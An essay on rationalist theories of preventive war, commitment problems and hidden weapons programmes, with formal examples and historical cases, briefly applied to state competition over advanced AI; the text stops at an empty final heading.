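# Preventive Attack, Commitment Problems and the Spiral Model in Races to Deploy New Military Technology

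## Why states that could bargain sometimes fight

A preventive attack is one that a state launches to stop a rival from becoming stronger later, when the rival is not about to attack. A rival's new weapons are a common motive. Israel bombed an Iraqi nuclear reactor in 1981 to keep Iraq from building nuclear weapons, and American officials debated a similar strike on North Korea in 1994. Other states in the same position have negotiated with the rival, hurried a weapon of their own into service, or waited. Scholars have several theories about which course a state will take, and some recent authors have applied them to the contest over advanced AI.

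War kills people and wrecks property, so two states that fight end up with less to divide than they had at the start. They could have agreed beforehand on whatever division the war produces and kept what the fighting destroyed. The political scientist James Fearon (1995), in *Rationalist Explanations for War*, argued that any account of war between rational states must therefore show both why a leader had reasons to fight and why the two leaders could not find a deal that both preferred to war. Robert Powell (2006), in *War as a Commitment Problem*, calls this the inefficiency puzzle.

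### The bargaining range

Because fighting harms both sides, there should be a deal that both prefer to war. Fearon treats war as a lottery in which each side has some chance of taking the whole prize. Suppose that states A and B dispute a territory that each values at 1. A would win a war with probability 0.6 and B with probability 0.4, and fighting would leave each side 0.1 worse off, whoever won. A can then expect 0.6 − 0.1 = 0.5 from war, and B can expect 0.4 − 0.1 = 0.3. Both do better than by fighting if A gets between 0.5 and 0.7 of the territory, because B then keeps more than 0.3.

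Fearon calls this interval the bargaining range. In general it runs from p − c<sub>A</sub> to p + c<sub>B</sub>, where p is A's chance of winning and c<sub>A</sub> and c<sub>B</sub> are the costs of war to A and B. Its position depends on p, and its width is the sum of the two costs (here 0.2), so a more destructive war leaves more room for a deal. But Fearon measures costs relative to the value of the prize. A state that thinks its survival is at stake may consider the costs of even a terrible war small by comparison, and then the range is narrow.

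Both states in the example expect to gain something from war, but each would gain more from a deal. The war therefore can't be explained just by saying that each side expected to benefit from fighting, though wars are often explained this way. Fearon makes the same objection to explaining war by anarchy, the absence of a world government to enforce law among states. Under anarchy nobody stops a state from attacking, but that does not explain why the state would choose war when a settlement would leave it better off.

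The result assumes that (1) there is a true probability that A would win, whatever each side believes about it, (2) leaders are not compulsive gamblers (Fearon allows that Hitler may have been an exception), and (3) the two sides can divide the prize. The third assumption looks the weakest. Two princes could not share the throne of Spain, for example, and the dispute over who would take it set off the Franco-Prussian War of 1870. Fearon replies that states can usually pay each other or bring in other issues, as when the United States bought Louisiana from France, and that they could even draw lots, as Mafia families have done to share out construction contracts. Powell adds that even when the prize cannot be divided, a lottery with the same odds as the war would leave both sides better off than fighting, but the loser might refuse to hand over the prize.

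Fearon also sets aside leaders who are irrational, and leaders who enjoy the benefits of war while soldiers and citizens suffer the losses. He thinks both matter in practice, but he asks whether wars would still happen without them, and finds two reasons they would.

### Private information and commitment problems

States know things about their own forces and will to fight that their rivals do not. This private information can hide the bargaining range. If A and B each believe that they would win with probability 0.8, each expects 0.7 from war after subtracting its costs, and no division of the territory gives both of them that much. They could find a deal by sharing what they know, so ignorance alone cannot cause the war, but each has reason to mislead the other. A state can get better terms by looking stronger than it is, and it can sometimes win a war by looking weaker. In 1904 Russian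 leaders were almost certain that they could defeat Japan and conceded little over Korea and Manchuria. The Japanese chief of staff put the odds at fifty-fifty if Japan attacked at once. Japan knew much more about both armies, but the Russians would have had no reason to believe a boast, and a full explanation would have revealed Japan's plan. Because states have reason to bluff, honest warnings can also fail. In July 1914 Russia's foreign minister said that his country would not tolerate military measures against Serbia, but Germany's foreign secretary had already told his ambassador in London to expect "some blustering in St. Petersburg". A costly signal is more likely to be believed, because a state with other intentions would not take the same action. Mobilising troops is an example, but it also makes war more likely.

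Powell doubts that private information is enough to explain war. In long civil wars, the sides learn each other's strength well but keep fighting. British leaders grew more certain of Hitler's aims during 1939, which made them more willing to go to war. Some wars look more like the result of a commitment problem, in which both sides prefer a deal to war but at least one would have reason to break it later. In the earlier example, suppose A and B both know that A's chance of victory will rise from 0.6 to 0.9 next year. The bargaining range will then move from 0.5–0.7 to 0.8–1.0. A can promise today to accept 0.6 forever, but no court could hold it to that promise. Next year A could demand at least 0.8, and B would have to give way or fight a war it would probably lose. So B may prefer to fight now, even though it knows exactly how strong A is and A would rather have peace. B's choice depends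 on how large the shift is compared with the costs of fighting.

A concession can cause the same problem when it strengthens the side that receives it. In 1939 Stalin demanded some small islands in the Gulf of Finland that he seems to have thought necessary for the defence of Leningrad. The Finns refused, largely because they did not trust him to stop there, and the Winter War followed. Fearon tentatively suggests that neither side wanted the war.

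### Preventive and preemptive attack

Israel's 1981 raid on Iraq was preventive. Iraq had no nuclear weapon, and Israeli leaders feared what it might do once it had one. A state attacks preemptively when it believes that its rival is about to strike and that going first is an advantage. The usual example is Israel's attack on Egyptian airfields in June 1967. Egyptian troops had massed in Sinai and Israeli leaders expected war, although historians still argue over whether Egypt meant to start one. Jack Levy's *Preventive War* separates the two kinds of attack by motive. In his account, preemptors do not want war but feel they have no choice, while states that attack preventively want a war soon because they expect a worse war, or a worse peace, later.

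Preemption has its own commitment problem. Fearon illustrates it with two gunslingers who would both rather live in peace than have a shoot-out, but who would each most like to shoot the other in the back. With no sheriff to enforce promises, neither can believe the other's. Suppose, in the earlier example, that A would win with probability 0.75 if it struck first and 0.45 if B did. A would then attack unless it had at least 0.65 of the territory, and B would attack if A had more than 0.55. Both would still prefer some divisions to war, but under any division at least one of them would gain by attacking first. Fearon doubts that this has often caused a war by itself. European leaders in 1914 held extreme views about the value of striking first, yet they had lived at peace for years with the same armies and railways. He thinks it more likely that a first-strike advantage makes other disputes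 harder to settle by narrowing the range of divisions both sides would keep.

Some writers call a preventive attack "preemptive." Delaney, in *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war?*, warns of "pre-emptive war" against a state that is close to building superhuman AI, but the attack Delaney describes would be preventive because it would come before that state had the means to dominate anyone. The distinction matters because the attacker has to know different things. A state considering preemption needs to judge whether an attack is coming within days, while one considering prevention must guess what a rival will be able to do, and will want to do, some years from now.

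### What makes a new technology dangerous

A state develops a technology when it learns how to build it, and deploys it when it puts it into use. Months or years may pass between the two. A rival thinking of attack would do best to act in this interval, because the weapon cannot yet be used against it. The builder therefore faces a window of vulnerability, when others know the weapon is coming but it does not yet protect the state building it. The builder also needs this time for testing. *Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022) models a race in which each state decides in each round whether to use a technology now or wait until it understands the technology better. A state can also settle for a safer but less capable version. A state that fears coming second may choose early deployment, which means using the technology before it would consider it safe enough if it had no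 rival.

A new weapon endangers other states partly because it may change who would win a war. But the technology may also fail, and the harm may spread beyond the state that built it. Anthrax escaped from a Soviet weapons laboratory in Sverdlovsk in 1979 and killed scores of people in the city. Criminals have stolen cyberweapons that the American government developed and used them against others. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, build their model around this kind of shared accident risk. Each state in the model most prefers to win the race and deploy the technology safely. A disaster harms all states equally, and for any state it is never better than a rival's safe success and usually worse. States still cut back on safety, because any effort they spend on it lowers their chance of winning.

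The Manhattan Project, the American effort to build the atomic bomb, raised both worries. In 1942 the physicist Edward Teller suggested that a bomb might ignite the atmosphere or the oceans. Further calculation made this look very unlikely, but Emery-Xu and colleagues recount that Teller and others remained uneasy until the first test in July 1945. The paper attributes the decision to press on partly to fear of a German bomb. That fear explains the start of the project better than it explains the test, since Germany had surrendered two months earlier. Germany had not come close to building a bomb, and Albert Einstein, who had urged the American government to take up the research, later regretted doing so for that reason.

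Being stronger than every rival does not remove the risk of accidents. *Technology Roulette* (2018), a report from the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, describes deterrence as "a strategy for reducing attacks, not accidents". Its advice to the American military includes helping opponents control their own technology, because a pathogen or an AI system that another country releases by mistake could also harm Americans.

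Advanced AI could be dangerous on both counts. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that matches humans across most cognitive tasks (*A Definition of AGI* (2025) takes a well-educated adult as the standard). Superintelligence is AI that far exceeds humans at nearly all of them. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025), in *Superintelligence Strategy*, argue that a state has cause for alarm if a rival builds such a system. Everyone is at risk if the rival loses control of it, and a rival that keeps control may be able to dictate terms to everyone else. It is far from certain that AI could give one country that much power, but Patell and Guest (2026), in *Demonstrating Restraint*, point out that believing it could may be enough to make a government act. The United States began work on an atomic bomb partly because Einstein and others feared that Germany would build one first, which it never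 did.

### Four choices

A state that expects a rival to deploy a new weapon can attack, bargain, speed up development of its own weapon, or wait. Levy's longer list includes covert action, finding allies and reviving the economy, but most of it fits under these four options if we count sabotage as a form of attack and alliances as a way to make waiting safer.

An attack is worth considering only if the setback to the rival would outweigh the attacker's own losses. Levy says a government would have to estimate whether the strike would work, how the target would respond, and how soon the target could rebuild. If the target can recover within a few years, the gain may be too brief to justify the risk. Bismarck compared preventive war to "suicide for fear of death".

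In a bargain, the builder would slow down, share the technology, or give something in return for keeping it. The builder has a reason to agree, since it would rather not be attacked while it is still weak. European powers once did something similar with territory. A state that gained land was expected to let its neighbours gain some too, which Fearon interprets as a way to remove their motive to attack. But as with A and B, the builder may break its promise once power has shifted.

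A state that speeds up its programme hopes to keep the balance even, but its rival may see this as a threat and speed up too. This is one form of the security dilemma. How hard the two sides race depends a good deal on what they expect the winner to gain. In *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, written for the American research organisation RAND, Frelinger and Mueller (2026) attribute the danger of an all-out race for AGI to the expectation that the first state to develop it will have an overwhelming and lasting advantage.

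States wait more often than one might expect from theories of war. Britain let the United States overtake it at the end of the nineteenth century, and the United States did not use force to stop the Soviet Union or China from getting nuclear weapons. Sometimes a government waits because it expects the other side's advantage to pass. Britain expected this of German rearmament in the mid-1930s and was wrong, or at least too hopeful. Levy is right that inaction is also a gamble, but a state can improve its odds by preparing while it waits. Frelinger and Mueller, for example, propose that the United States make its AI industry more resilient so that it can deter conflict without giving up technical progress.

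Governments combine these choices, and may negotiate while speeding up their own weapons development. A state that is building the weapon and expects an attack can hide the programme, rush to finish it, or offer concessions to gain time. Levy notes that most historical studies of preventive war have neglected the builder's choices and concentrated on the state considering an attack.

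## The case that a coming shift in power makes attack rational

A state that is building a powerful weapon would usually rather make concessions to a worried rival than fight it. Fearon and Powell worked out when it can offer enough to prevent an attack. Sometimes it can't, even if both governments know each other's strength and intentions perfectly and neither wants conquest. Lake and Wan (2025), in *Paradigm Shift*, report that widely used textbooks now explain war this way, as failed bargaining, rather than as the pursuit of victory.

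### When the rising state cannot offer enough

In Fearon's model of preventive war, as Powell restates it, two states divide a territory in each of infinitely many rounds. The whole territory is worth 1 per round. In each round the declining state proposes a division, and the rising state accepts it or goes to war. The winner of a war keeps the whole territory permanently, but fighting destroys a fraction d of its value. The rising state would win a war with probability p in the first round and p + Δ in any later round. Both states value later rounds less, by a discount factor δ per round. If δ is 0.9, a gain in the next round is worth nine-tenths of the same gain now, and owning the undamaged territory forever is worth 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + …, or 10.

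Suppose that p = 0.3 and d = 0.2. If the declining state fights now, it has a 0.7 chance of winning a territory that has lost a fifth of its value, so it expects 0.7 × 0.8 × 10 = 5.6. If it waits, it can get at most the whole territory in the first round, worth 1. From the second round, the rising state will accept no less than it could get by fighting. With Δ = 0.2, its chance of winning rises to 0.5, so it can insist on 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.4 of the territory. The declining state keeps 0.6 in every later round, worth 5.4 today. Waiting is therefore worth at most 6.4, and the declining state has no reason to attack. With Δ = 0.4, the rising state's chance of winning rises to 0.7, and it can insist on 0.7 × 0.8 = 0.56. Waiting is then worth at most 1 + 3.96 = 4.96, so the declining state does better by fighting.

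Both states would do better under a binding deal than by fighting. The rising state expects only 2.4 from war. If it could commit to taking 0.35 of the territory in every round, it would get 3.5 and its rival 6.5. But from the second round it could get 0.56 by threatening war, and the declining state knows this. The rising state can offer all the territory in the first round to make up for breaking its promise later, but that is still too little, because it has only one round before the balance changes.

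The more patient the states are, the less this first payment matters. For very patient states (δ close to 1), Powell finds that the declining state is sure to fight if

Δ(1 − d) > d.

The left side is what the declining state gains in each round by fighting before the shift instead of after it. The right side is the share of the territory's value that the war destroys. The shift must therefore be larger than d/(1 − d). If war would destroy a tenth of the value, the rival's chance of winning must rise by just over 0.11. If war would destroy a fifth, the rise must exceed 0.25, and if two-fifths, about 0.67. If war would destroy half or more, no shift is large enough, because a probability cannot rise by more than 1. In the example, where δ is 0.9, the first payment still matters and raises the threshold from 0.25 to about 0.31.

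War happens more easily in Fearon's original version, because he treats the losses from war as a single loss (c<sub>B</sub> for the declining state) and not as lasting damage. His declining state attacks when δp₂ − p₁ > c<sub>B</sub>(1 − δ)², where p₁ and p₂ are the rising state's chances of winning before and after the shift. As δ approaches 1, the right side approaches zero, so almost any permanent rise would lead to war between very patient states, for whom a one-time loss matters little compared with a permanently better share. This would fairly describe a short war with light damage. For a war that ruined cities and industries for a generation, Powell's version seems closer to the truth, and only a much larger shift would make such a war worthwhile.

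Powell also gives a general condition that does not depend on the details of the bargaining. Let M<sub>R</sub>(t) and M<sub>D</sub>(t) be what the rising and declining states could each secure by force in round t, and let V be the value of everything the two have to divide from then on. The rising state can hand over this round's territory, worth 1. For the future it can credibly promise only what will be left after it has taken what it could then win by force, which is δ[V − M<sub>R</sub>(t+1)] in today's terms. War follows if the two together come to less than M<sub>D</sub>(t). Rearranged, this is

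δM<sub>R</sub>(t+1) − M<sub>R</sub>(t) > V − [M<sub>R</sub>(t) + M<sub>D</sub>(t)].

The left side measures how much the amount the rising state could take by force grows in one round. The right side is the bargaining surplus, which is what the two states would together save by not fighting. In the example, the surplus is 10 − (2.4 + 5.6) = 2, while the larger shift in power is 2.64 and the smaller one is 1.2. Powell had already found the same condition in models of coups, prolonged civil wars and politicians who limit what their successors can do before leaving office, none of which involve relations between states.

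### Slow but lasting shifts

The political scientist Colin Krainin extended Powell's argument to slow but persistent shifts in power, which can also lead to war. Powell's condition can miss these shifts because it compares one round with the next. For example, if a war would destroy a tenth of the territory's value and the rising state's chance of winning goes from 0.3 to 0.7 in four steps of 0.1, no single step meets the condition. Even between very patient states, each step gives 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.09, just short of the 0.1 that war would destroy.

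But the declining state can look more than one round ahead. Fighting at once is worth 0.7 × 0.9 × 10 = 6.3. If the state waits, it can at best have the whole territory for four rounds, worth 3.44, and then 0.37 of it in every later round, worth another 2.43 today. The total, about 5.87, is less than 6.3, so the declining state attacks in the first round even though the rising state could concede everything for four rounds instead of one.

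A slower shift can remove the reason for war. If the same rise is spread over forty rounds, in steps of 0.01, waiting can be worth as much as 7.3 to the declining state, comfortably more than war. But if both states are also more patient, with δ = 0.99, attacking is rational again, because fighting is worth 63 and waiting at most about 58. (The totals are larger because later rounds count for more.) The incentive to attack therefore depends on how much of the shift falls within the period that leaders care about. A government that plans for decades could have reason to attack over a change that one facing an election next year would ignore.

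### Decline as a motive

The declining state in these models expects to give way once power has shifted and accept peace on worse terms, not to be attacked. Fearon thinks leaders contemplating preventive war usually have this outcome to fear. His example is the American-led war over Kuwait in 1991. Even an Iraq that had gone on to conquer Saudi Arabia would not have invaded the United States, but it would have had a great deal of leverage over a country that relied on oil. He also points out that the declining state has its own commitment problem. If it could bind itself to fight later rather than accept worse terms, its bargaining power would not fall, and it would not need to attack now.

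Scholars wrote about decline as a motive for war long before anyone modeled it this way. Levy, in *Declining Power and the Preventive Motivation for War*, relates the strength of the motive to how fast a state expects to decline, how far behind it expects to fall, how likely it thinks a future war is, and its chance of winning one now with acceptable losses. Most of these factors have a counterpart in Powell's model, but the likelihood of a later war does not, because the model has no later war. Levy has good reason to include it. If leaders are sure that a war is coming, the damage it would do is no longer a reason to wait, and even a small shift in power can lead them to attack. Germany's chief of staff, Helmuth von Moltke, said in 1912 that he thought war unavoidable and "the sooner the better", and Frederick the Great seems to have reasoned in much the same way before the Seven Years'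 War.

Copeland (2000), in *The Origins of Major War*, built a fuller theory on the older realist tradition, which had mostly compared states' power at one moment. According to notes on the book at adambrown.info, three things matter to a dominant state in decline: its present lead, how deep the decline will be if it does nothing drastic, and how likely that decline is. Such a state can take a hard line short of all-out war, which may halt its decline but also raises the risk of a war nobody intended. The models of Fearon and Powell leave out this middle course, although a good many governments have taken it. Levy adds Copeland's argument that preventive attack is more likely when there are only two great powers than when there are several, because the declining one has few possible allies against its rival and less to fear from third states if the war leaves it weaker.

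The historical record gives the theory some support, though less than the mathematics might suggest. The historian A.J.P. Taylor wrote that every war between the great powers from 1848 to 1918 began as a preventive war, but Levy could not think of any war that the preventive motive alone was enough to cause. In 1914 German generals were confident that they could beat Russia on its own for years to come, but feared that by 1917 they might be unable to beat Russia and France together. A stronger Russia could also press harder in the Balkans, where Austria-Hungary, Germany's ally, thought its own survival was at stake. Russia might well have promised restraint there to avoid a war, but Fearon thinks such a promise was so plainly unenforceable that it was not worth proposing. This fits the model closely. Yet German leaders seem to have hoped at the start of the crisis that Russia would accept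 Austria's demands on Serbia, which is odd if they had already decided to fight before it was too late. Fearon concludes that fear of Russia's growth made Berlin much readier to risk war, but that the war also had other causes.

### First-strike advantage

Fearon's gunslingers have a commitment problem even though neither is growing stronger. People who expect to meet again can often cooperate because each can punish the other for cheating. The prospect of future meetings does not help the gunslingers, because one who is killed cannot punish the other.

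Fearon's condition for states is simple. Let p<sub>f</sub> be A's chance of winning if it strikes first and p<sub>s</sub> its chance if B does. No division is safe from attack by one side or the other if

p<sub>f</sub> − p<sub>s</sub> > c<sub>A</sub> + c<sub>B</sub>,

that is, if the gain from striking first exceeds the combined costs of war. In the earlier example the gain was 0.30 and the combined costs were 0.2. If the gain were half as large (0.675 against 0.525), there would be divisions that neither state would attack to overturn, but only those giving A between 0.575 and 0.625 of the territory. Without any first-strike advantage the range would be four times as wide.

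Powell shows that a first-strike advantage also creates a shift in power. A state that negotiates for another round gives its rival the chance to strike first. If striking first raises a state's probability of winning by f and being struck first lowers it by f, then choosing to negotiate lowers that probability by 2f. Patient states are sure to fight if 2f(1 − d) > d, which is the condition for preventive war with 2f in place of Δ. Here the shift comes from the decision to keep negotiating rather than from anything a rival has built.

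"Offensive advantage" can mean several things, and Fearon finds that only better odds for the attacker create this problem. If attacking just takes fewer resources than defending, the range of safe divisions narrows but does not disappear. Some weapons make both total victory and total defeat more likely and stalemate less likely, which may make states that care most about survival less willing to fight.

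Other scholars describe preemption as a case where neither state wants to attack unless it expects the other to. Fearon doubts that two governments in that position would fail to negotiate a way out, which seems right if they can talk in time. Political considerations can also outweigh the military gain from going first. Levy notes that German leaders in 1914 wanted a war to block Russia's rise but insisted on letting Russia mobilise first, so that Russia would take the blame.

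### Prizes that bring power

In the third kind of commitment problem, the thing in dispute is a source of strength. Stalin seems to have seen the Finnish islands this way in 1939. Powell's examples include Czechoslovakia at the Munich conference of 1938 and the Golan Heights, the high ground between Israel and Syria, in 1967.

As Powell recounts, *Bargaining Over Objects that Influence Future Bargaining Power* (Fearon 1996) shows formally that, surprisingly, the fear of further demands need not cause war. If each small piece of territory changes the odds of victory only slightly, the two states never fight. The stronger bargainer asks for a little at a time, and each demand leaves the other state indifferent between giving way and going to war. The other state can therefore lose a great deal without ever facing a demand worth fighting over.

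War becomes possible when a small concession causes a jump in power, as control of a mountain pass or a river crossing might. In Fearon's version, even a tiny jump can be enough if the states are patient. Since almost every landscape has rivers and ridges, that would make war over territory very hard to avoid. But Powell shows that the result is fragile. If war destroys a fixed fraction d of the territory's value, and the state that has to give ground also makes the offers, the jump must be at least d/(1 − d) for war to occur. This is the same threshold as for preventive war, and it equals 0.25 if war would destroy a fifth of the value.

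Acquiring a new weapon can shift power more than gaining control of a river. A state's first nuclear weapon gives it a capability that no amount of conventional rearmament could. A rival that lets the state finish the bomb in return for a promise of good behaviour is making a concession that itself strengthens the state, and cannot easily divide that concession into small steps.

### Arms bills and rivals at home

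Powell describes two other ways in which fully informed states might fight. In one, power does not need to shift. Most bargaining models count what war destroys but leave out what states spend on arms in peacetime. A state at peace may have to keep large forces to deter an attack, and winning a war would let it spend that money on something else. If we set aside any advantage from attacking, at least one of two very patient states will prefer war when their combined military spending takes up a larger share of their resources than the war would destroy. If war would destroy a fifth of those resources (d = 0.2), the two states would have to spend more than a fifth of everything they produce on their militaries, year after year. Few states have spent that much for long in peacetime.

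In 1953, before the Soviet Union had a large nuclear force, President Eisenhower wrote to his secretary of state, John Foster Dulles, that the expense of permanent readiness might "drive us to war" or into some kind of dictatorship. The United States might then have to consider starting a war at the best moment, he wrote. He apparently believed that deterrence would work but doubted that the country could afford it indefinitely. The United States paid for several more decades of deterrence without going to war with the Soviet Union or becoming a dictatorship.

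The other possibility concerns power inside a state. Suppose a ruling faction is more likely to stay in office if it wins a war than if it accepts a peaceful settlement. It may then prefer a large share of what is left after the war to a smaller expected share of an undamaged country. Its domestic opponents would gain by promising to look after it if they came to power, but they cannot bind themselves to that promise either. A settlement that would leave both countries better off overall can therefore fail because it offers too little to the ruling faction, even if the terms are generous to that faction's country.

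### Bargaining over the shift itself

A rising state can usually alter the coming change in power, but all these models assume that states can only foresee it. Chadefaux (2011), in *Bargaining over power*, asks why such a state would not give up some of its future strength to avoid a war now. In his model, the two states bargain over territory and over the military resources that determine who would win a war. He proves that they then never fight, however large or fast the shift would otherwise have been.

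In the first example, the rising state was going to improve its chance of winning from 0.3 to 0.7, and its rival would have attacked. Suppose the rising state agrees to stop at 0.6. Waiting is now worth up to 5.68 to the declining state, slightly more than the 5.6 it expects from war. The rising state gets 4.32 instead of the 2.4 it could expect from war. It does not have to promise to behave well once it is stronger, because it will not be strong enough to gain from behaving badly. But its rival must believe that it will stop.

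Chadefaux finds several historical cases. In the eighteenth century the French minister Choiseul kept the navy at about two-thirds the size of Britain's to avoid provoking a preventive attack. The partition of Poland in 1772, in which Poland had no say, gave Austria territory to make up for Russia's gains against Turkey, which had alarmed Austrian leaders. Under the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 the United States, which was on course to overtake the British fleet, agreed to limits that involved destroying 15 existing ships and 11 unfinished ones. In 1951 France and West Germany placed their coal and steel industries under a common authority that could inspect them and impose fines, so that West Germany could keep growing without leaving France uncertain about how it was using its steel.

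These cases show that states do trade away power, but they are weaker evidence that wars would have followed otherwise. Britain and the United States had serious quarrels in the 1920s, but few historians would say they were close to war. The Cuban missile crisis of 1962 is a better test, because it concerned new weapons and the danger was obvious. The Soviet Union would have gained bargaining power once its missiles in Cuba became operational, and the two sides settled the crisis by negotiating over the missiles themselves. Chadefaux also argues that the successes are hard to see, because a state that expects trouble may never start the build-up, leaving no crisis for historians to study. He thinks this may explain why preemptive wars are so rare. That is plausible, but preemptive wars would also be rare if power shifts were less dangerous than the theory implies.

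Chadefaux acknowledges that such bargains can fail. States cannot hand over some kinds of strength, such as knowledge and military experience. Other kinds, such as the first nuclear weapon, which is again his example, may not be divisible enough for a state to give up just the right amount. If the state offers too little, its rival attacks anyway, but if it offers too much, it then has to rely on its rival's promises.

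A country may also value the sources of its power for their own sake. China might scrap a warship to reassure its neighbours, but it would hardly give up economic growth. Chadefaux shows that war can follow in such cases if the rising state cares less about the future than the declining one does, because the rising state will not make large sacrifices today for peace later. He suggests that the most dangerous pair would be an impatient democracy rising against a patient autocracy, though he admits that a government's patience is hard to measure.

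A state with several rivals also finds it harder to reassure any one of them, because weapons it gives up to calm one neighbour are no longer available against another. Leaders may face opposition to the deal at home too. After the Japanese prime minister Hamaguchi signed a further naval agreement in 1930, right-wing politicians and the army regarded it as treason, and someone tried to kill him that same year. A new government can also undo what the old one agreed. Japan renounced the Washington treaty in 1934, and its limits lapsed two years later.

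This last case points to a weakness in the proof. In Chadefaux's model, military resources change hands only by agreement, so the rising state cannot regain what it gives up without the other side's consent, but real states can rearm. The bargain is therefore more dependable for weapons that take years to replace, such as battleships, than for weapons whose builders can start again in a few months. A rival can safely accept the bargain if it would notice the rebuilding early enough to respond.

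Advance notice also matters when there is no bargain. A government may drop a weapons programme because it expects to be attacked if it continues, and Monteiro makes this possibility central to the explanation of preventive war in *When Do Power Shifts Lead to War?*. The threat only works if the rival can see the programme. American aircraft photographed the missile sites in Cuba before the missiles were ready, but a laboratory is easier to hide.

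## The case that war comes only when weapons programmes are hidden

Most models of preventive war take the coming shift in power as given. Debs and Monteiro (2014), in *Known Unknowns*, object that most large and rapid shifts come from a government's decision to build weapons, not from economic growth. Kocher, in *Commitment Problems and Preventive War*, illustrates this by contrasting Germany and Japan with Iran. The German and Japanese economies gained quickly on the American one in the 1980s, but both countries chose not to build powerful forces or nuclear weapons, and the United States never saw them as a military threat. Iran has, if anything, been falling behind the United States, yet a decision to build a nuclear bomb could make it safe from an American invasion for the first time.

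If a shift in power depends on a government's choice to build a weapon, the threat of attack may prevent it. The government will not start work if it expects a stronger rival to notice and attack before the weapon is ready. Debs and Monteiro conclude that there is no war when the rival can see the investment perfectly. In their argument, the window of vulnerability before the weapon is finished helps to keep the peace, even though it looks like the most dangerous time in the programme, because it gives the rival time to carry out its threat.

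### Why hidden investment leads to war

In Debs and Monteiro's game, a potential builder first decides whether to invest in a weapon. Its rival then gets an imperfect signal of that decision, so it may miss a programme that exists. Finally, before any weapon is finished, the rival decides whether to attack.

A simplified version without the bargaining shows how this can end in war. Suppose the weapon would let the builder take 40 points from its rival, each side would lose 10 in a war, and the programme costs 12. If there is a programme, the rival has an even chance of finding it, and the rival never gets a false alarm. If the rival finds a programme, it attacks, since losing 10 is better than losing 40.

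If the rival attacked only when it had found something, the builder could expect 0.5 × 40 − 0.5 × 10 = 15 from a programme that costs 12, so it would build. But if the builder was sure to build, the rival would attack even without evidence, and the builder would have wasted its money. The builder would then prefer not to build, which would remove the rival's reason to attack and make building attractive again. In equilibrium, therefore, both sides randomise: the builder invests with probability 0.4, and a rival that has found nothing attacks with probability 0.2.

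A rival that has found no programme is willing to attack if it puts the chance of a hidden one at one in four, which is the cost of war (10) divided by the loss that war would prevent (40). Three-quarters of its attacks without evidence will therefore hit a state that was not building anything. If we also count attacks on programmes it has found, war breaks out 36 per cent of the time, and a third of the wars are mistaken.

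Suppose that the weapon is twice as powerful and the rival would lose 80. An attack is now justified if the rival thinks there is a one-in-eight chance of a programme. The builder invests less often (22 per cent of the time) because it is more likely to be attacked. War still becomes more common, breaking out about 70 per cent of the time, and almost three-quarters of the wars are mistaken. A more reliable method of attack also lowers the level of suspicion needed to justify attacking. If an attack on the first weapon worked only half the time, the rival would need to think a programme at least 50 per cent likely before it attacked.

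The rival can keep the peace without perfect information. In the first example, the builder decides not to build the weapon once the chance of discovery passes 56 per cent. For the more powerful weapon, the threshold is 76 per cent.

### Iraq in 2003

Debs and Monteiro apply their theory to the American-led invasion of Iraq in 2003. Iraq had tried to build nuclear weapons before, and the American government wrongly believed that it was trying again. Saddam Hussein had obstructed weapons inspectors for years, which made him look as if he was hiding a nuclear programme. But he also had reason to fear that inspectors would learn where his other forces and defences were, and that his enemies might use the information. The United States thought an Iraqi bomb would be very harmful and expected to win a war with little loss, so in Debs and Monteiro's model it needed only a modest suspicion to attack.

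The political scientist David Lake, who debated the case with Debs and Monteiro on the blog Duck of Minerva, doubted that there was much uncertainty to explain, since practically everyone in the administration was convinced that Iraq was developing weapons of mass destruction. This is a serious objection because states in the game hold beliefs that fit their evidence, even when those beliefs turn out to be wrong. Two weeks before the invasion, the International Atomic Energy Agency told the UN Security Council that its inspectors had found no sign of a revived nuclear programme. The game explains why a government might attack on a suspicion, but it doesn't explain why the administration treated its suspicion as a fact.

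Other explanations of the war don't depend on a hidden programme. Coe (2012), in *Economic Origins of War and Peace*, attributes the war to the cost of arming in peacetime, the burden that worried Eisenhower in 1953.

### Waiting until success looks near

A rival may know about a programme without knowing how close it is to success. The United States knew in the late 1940s that the Soviet Union was working on a bomb, and Egypt knew about Israel's programme long before it succeeded. Bas and Coe (2012), in *Arms Diffusion and War*, model this kind of uncertainty. In their main case the rival already has the weapon, and the builder has some chance λ of copying it in each round. The two states bargain as in the models of Fearon and Powell. The rival attacks if

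λ × δ/(1 − δ) × (Δ − c<sub>R</sub> − c<sub>B</sub>) > 1 − (p − c<sub>R</sub>).

Here p is the rival's present chance of winning a war, Δ is how far that chance will fall if the builder succeeds, c<sub>R</sub> and c<sub>B</sub> are the rival's and the builder's losses from war in each round, and δ is the discount factor. The left side is what the rival can expect to lose by leaving the programme alone for one more round. The right side is the most it can gain by waiting, because the builder can concede at most the whole prize for that round.

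Suppose that p is 0.8, Δ is 0.3, each side's costs are 0.05, and δ is 0.9, with each round lasting a year. The rival will attack once it thinks the builder has about a 14 per cent chance of succeeding in the coming year. If that chance is 2 per cent in the first year, 5 in the second, 10 in the third and 20 in the fourth, the rival waits until the start of the fourth year to attack. By then there is about a one in six chance that the builder already has the weapon. Bas and Coe call such a builder "lucky." Waiting was still reasonable, because attacking earlier would have meant fighting a war that the rival might have put off.

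They think this helps explain why the United States did not attack the Soviet Union before the Soviet test of 1949. Truman had imagined an attack, and in a private note of June 1946 he wrote of dropping an atomic bomb on Stalin. But American officials expected the Soviet Union to need much longer to build a bomb. Other accounts emphasise that the United States was unprepared for another war, or had moral objections to starting one. These accounts may well be true too, and both factors would have made the United States willing to tolerate a higher chance of Soviet success.

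In the model, a builder has a reason to conceal its progress even after everyone knows it has a programme, because a rival that could see everything would wait until the last moment and then attack. Without that information, the rival has to guess when the weapon will be ready, and the possible dates may cover so many years that it never judges the danger in any single year high enough to justify an attack.

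Bas and Coe also add the fear of a later war, which Powell's model lacked. In their version, either state might get the weapon first, and whichever does may attack to keep the other from catching up. This prospect can make a state fight before anyone has the weapon. They suggest, controversially, that Egyptian fears of an Israeli bomb contributed in this way to the 1967 war, in which Israel struck first.

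### Attacking on suspicion

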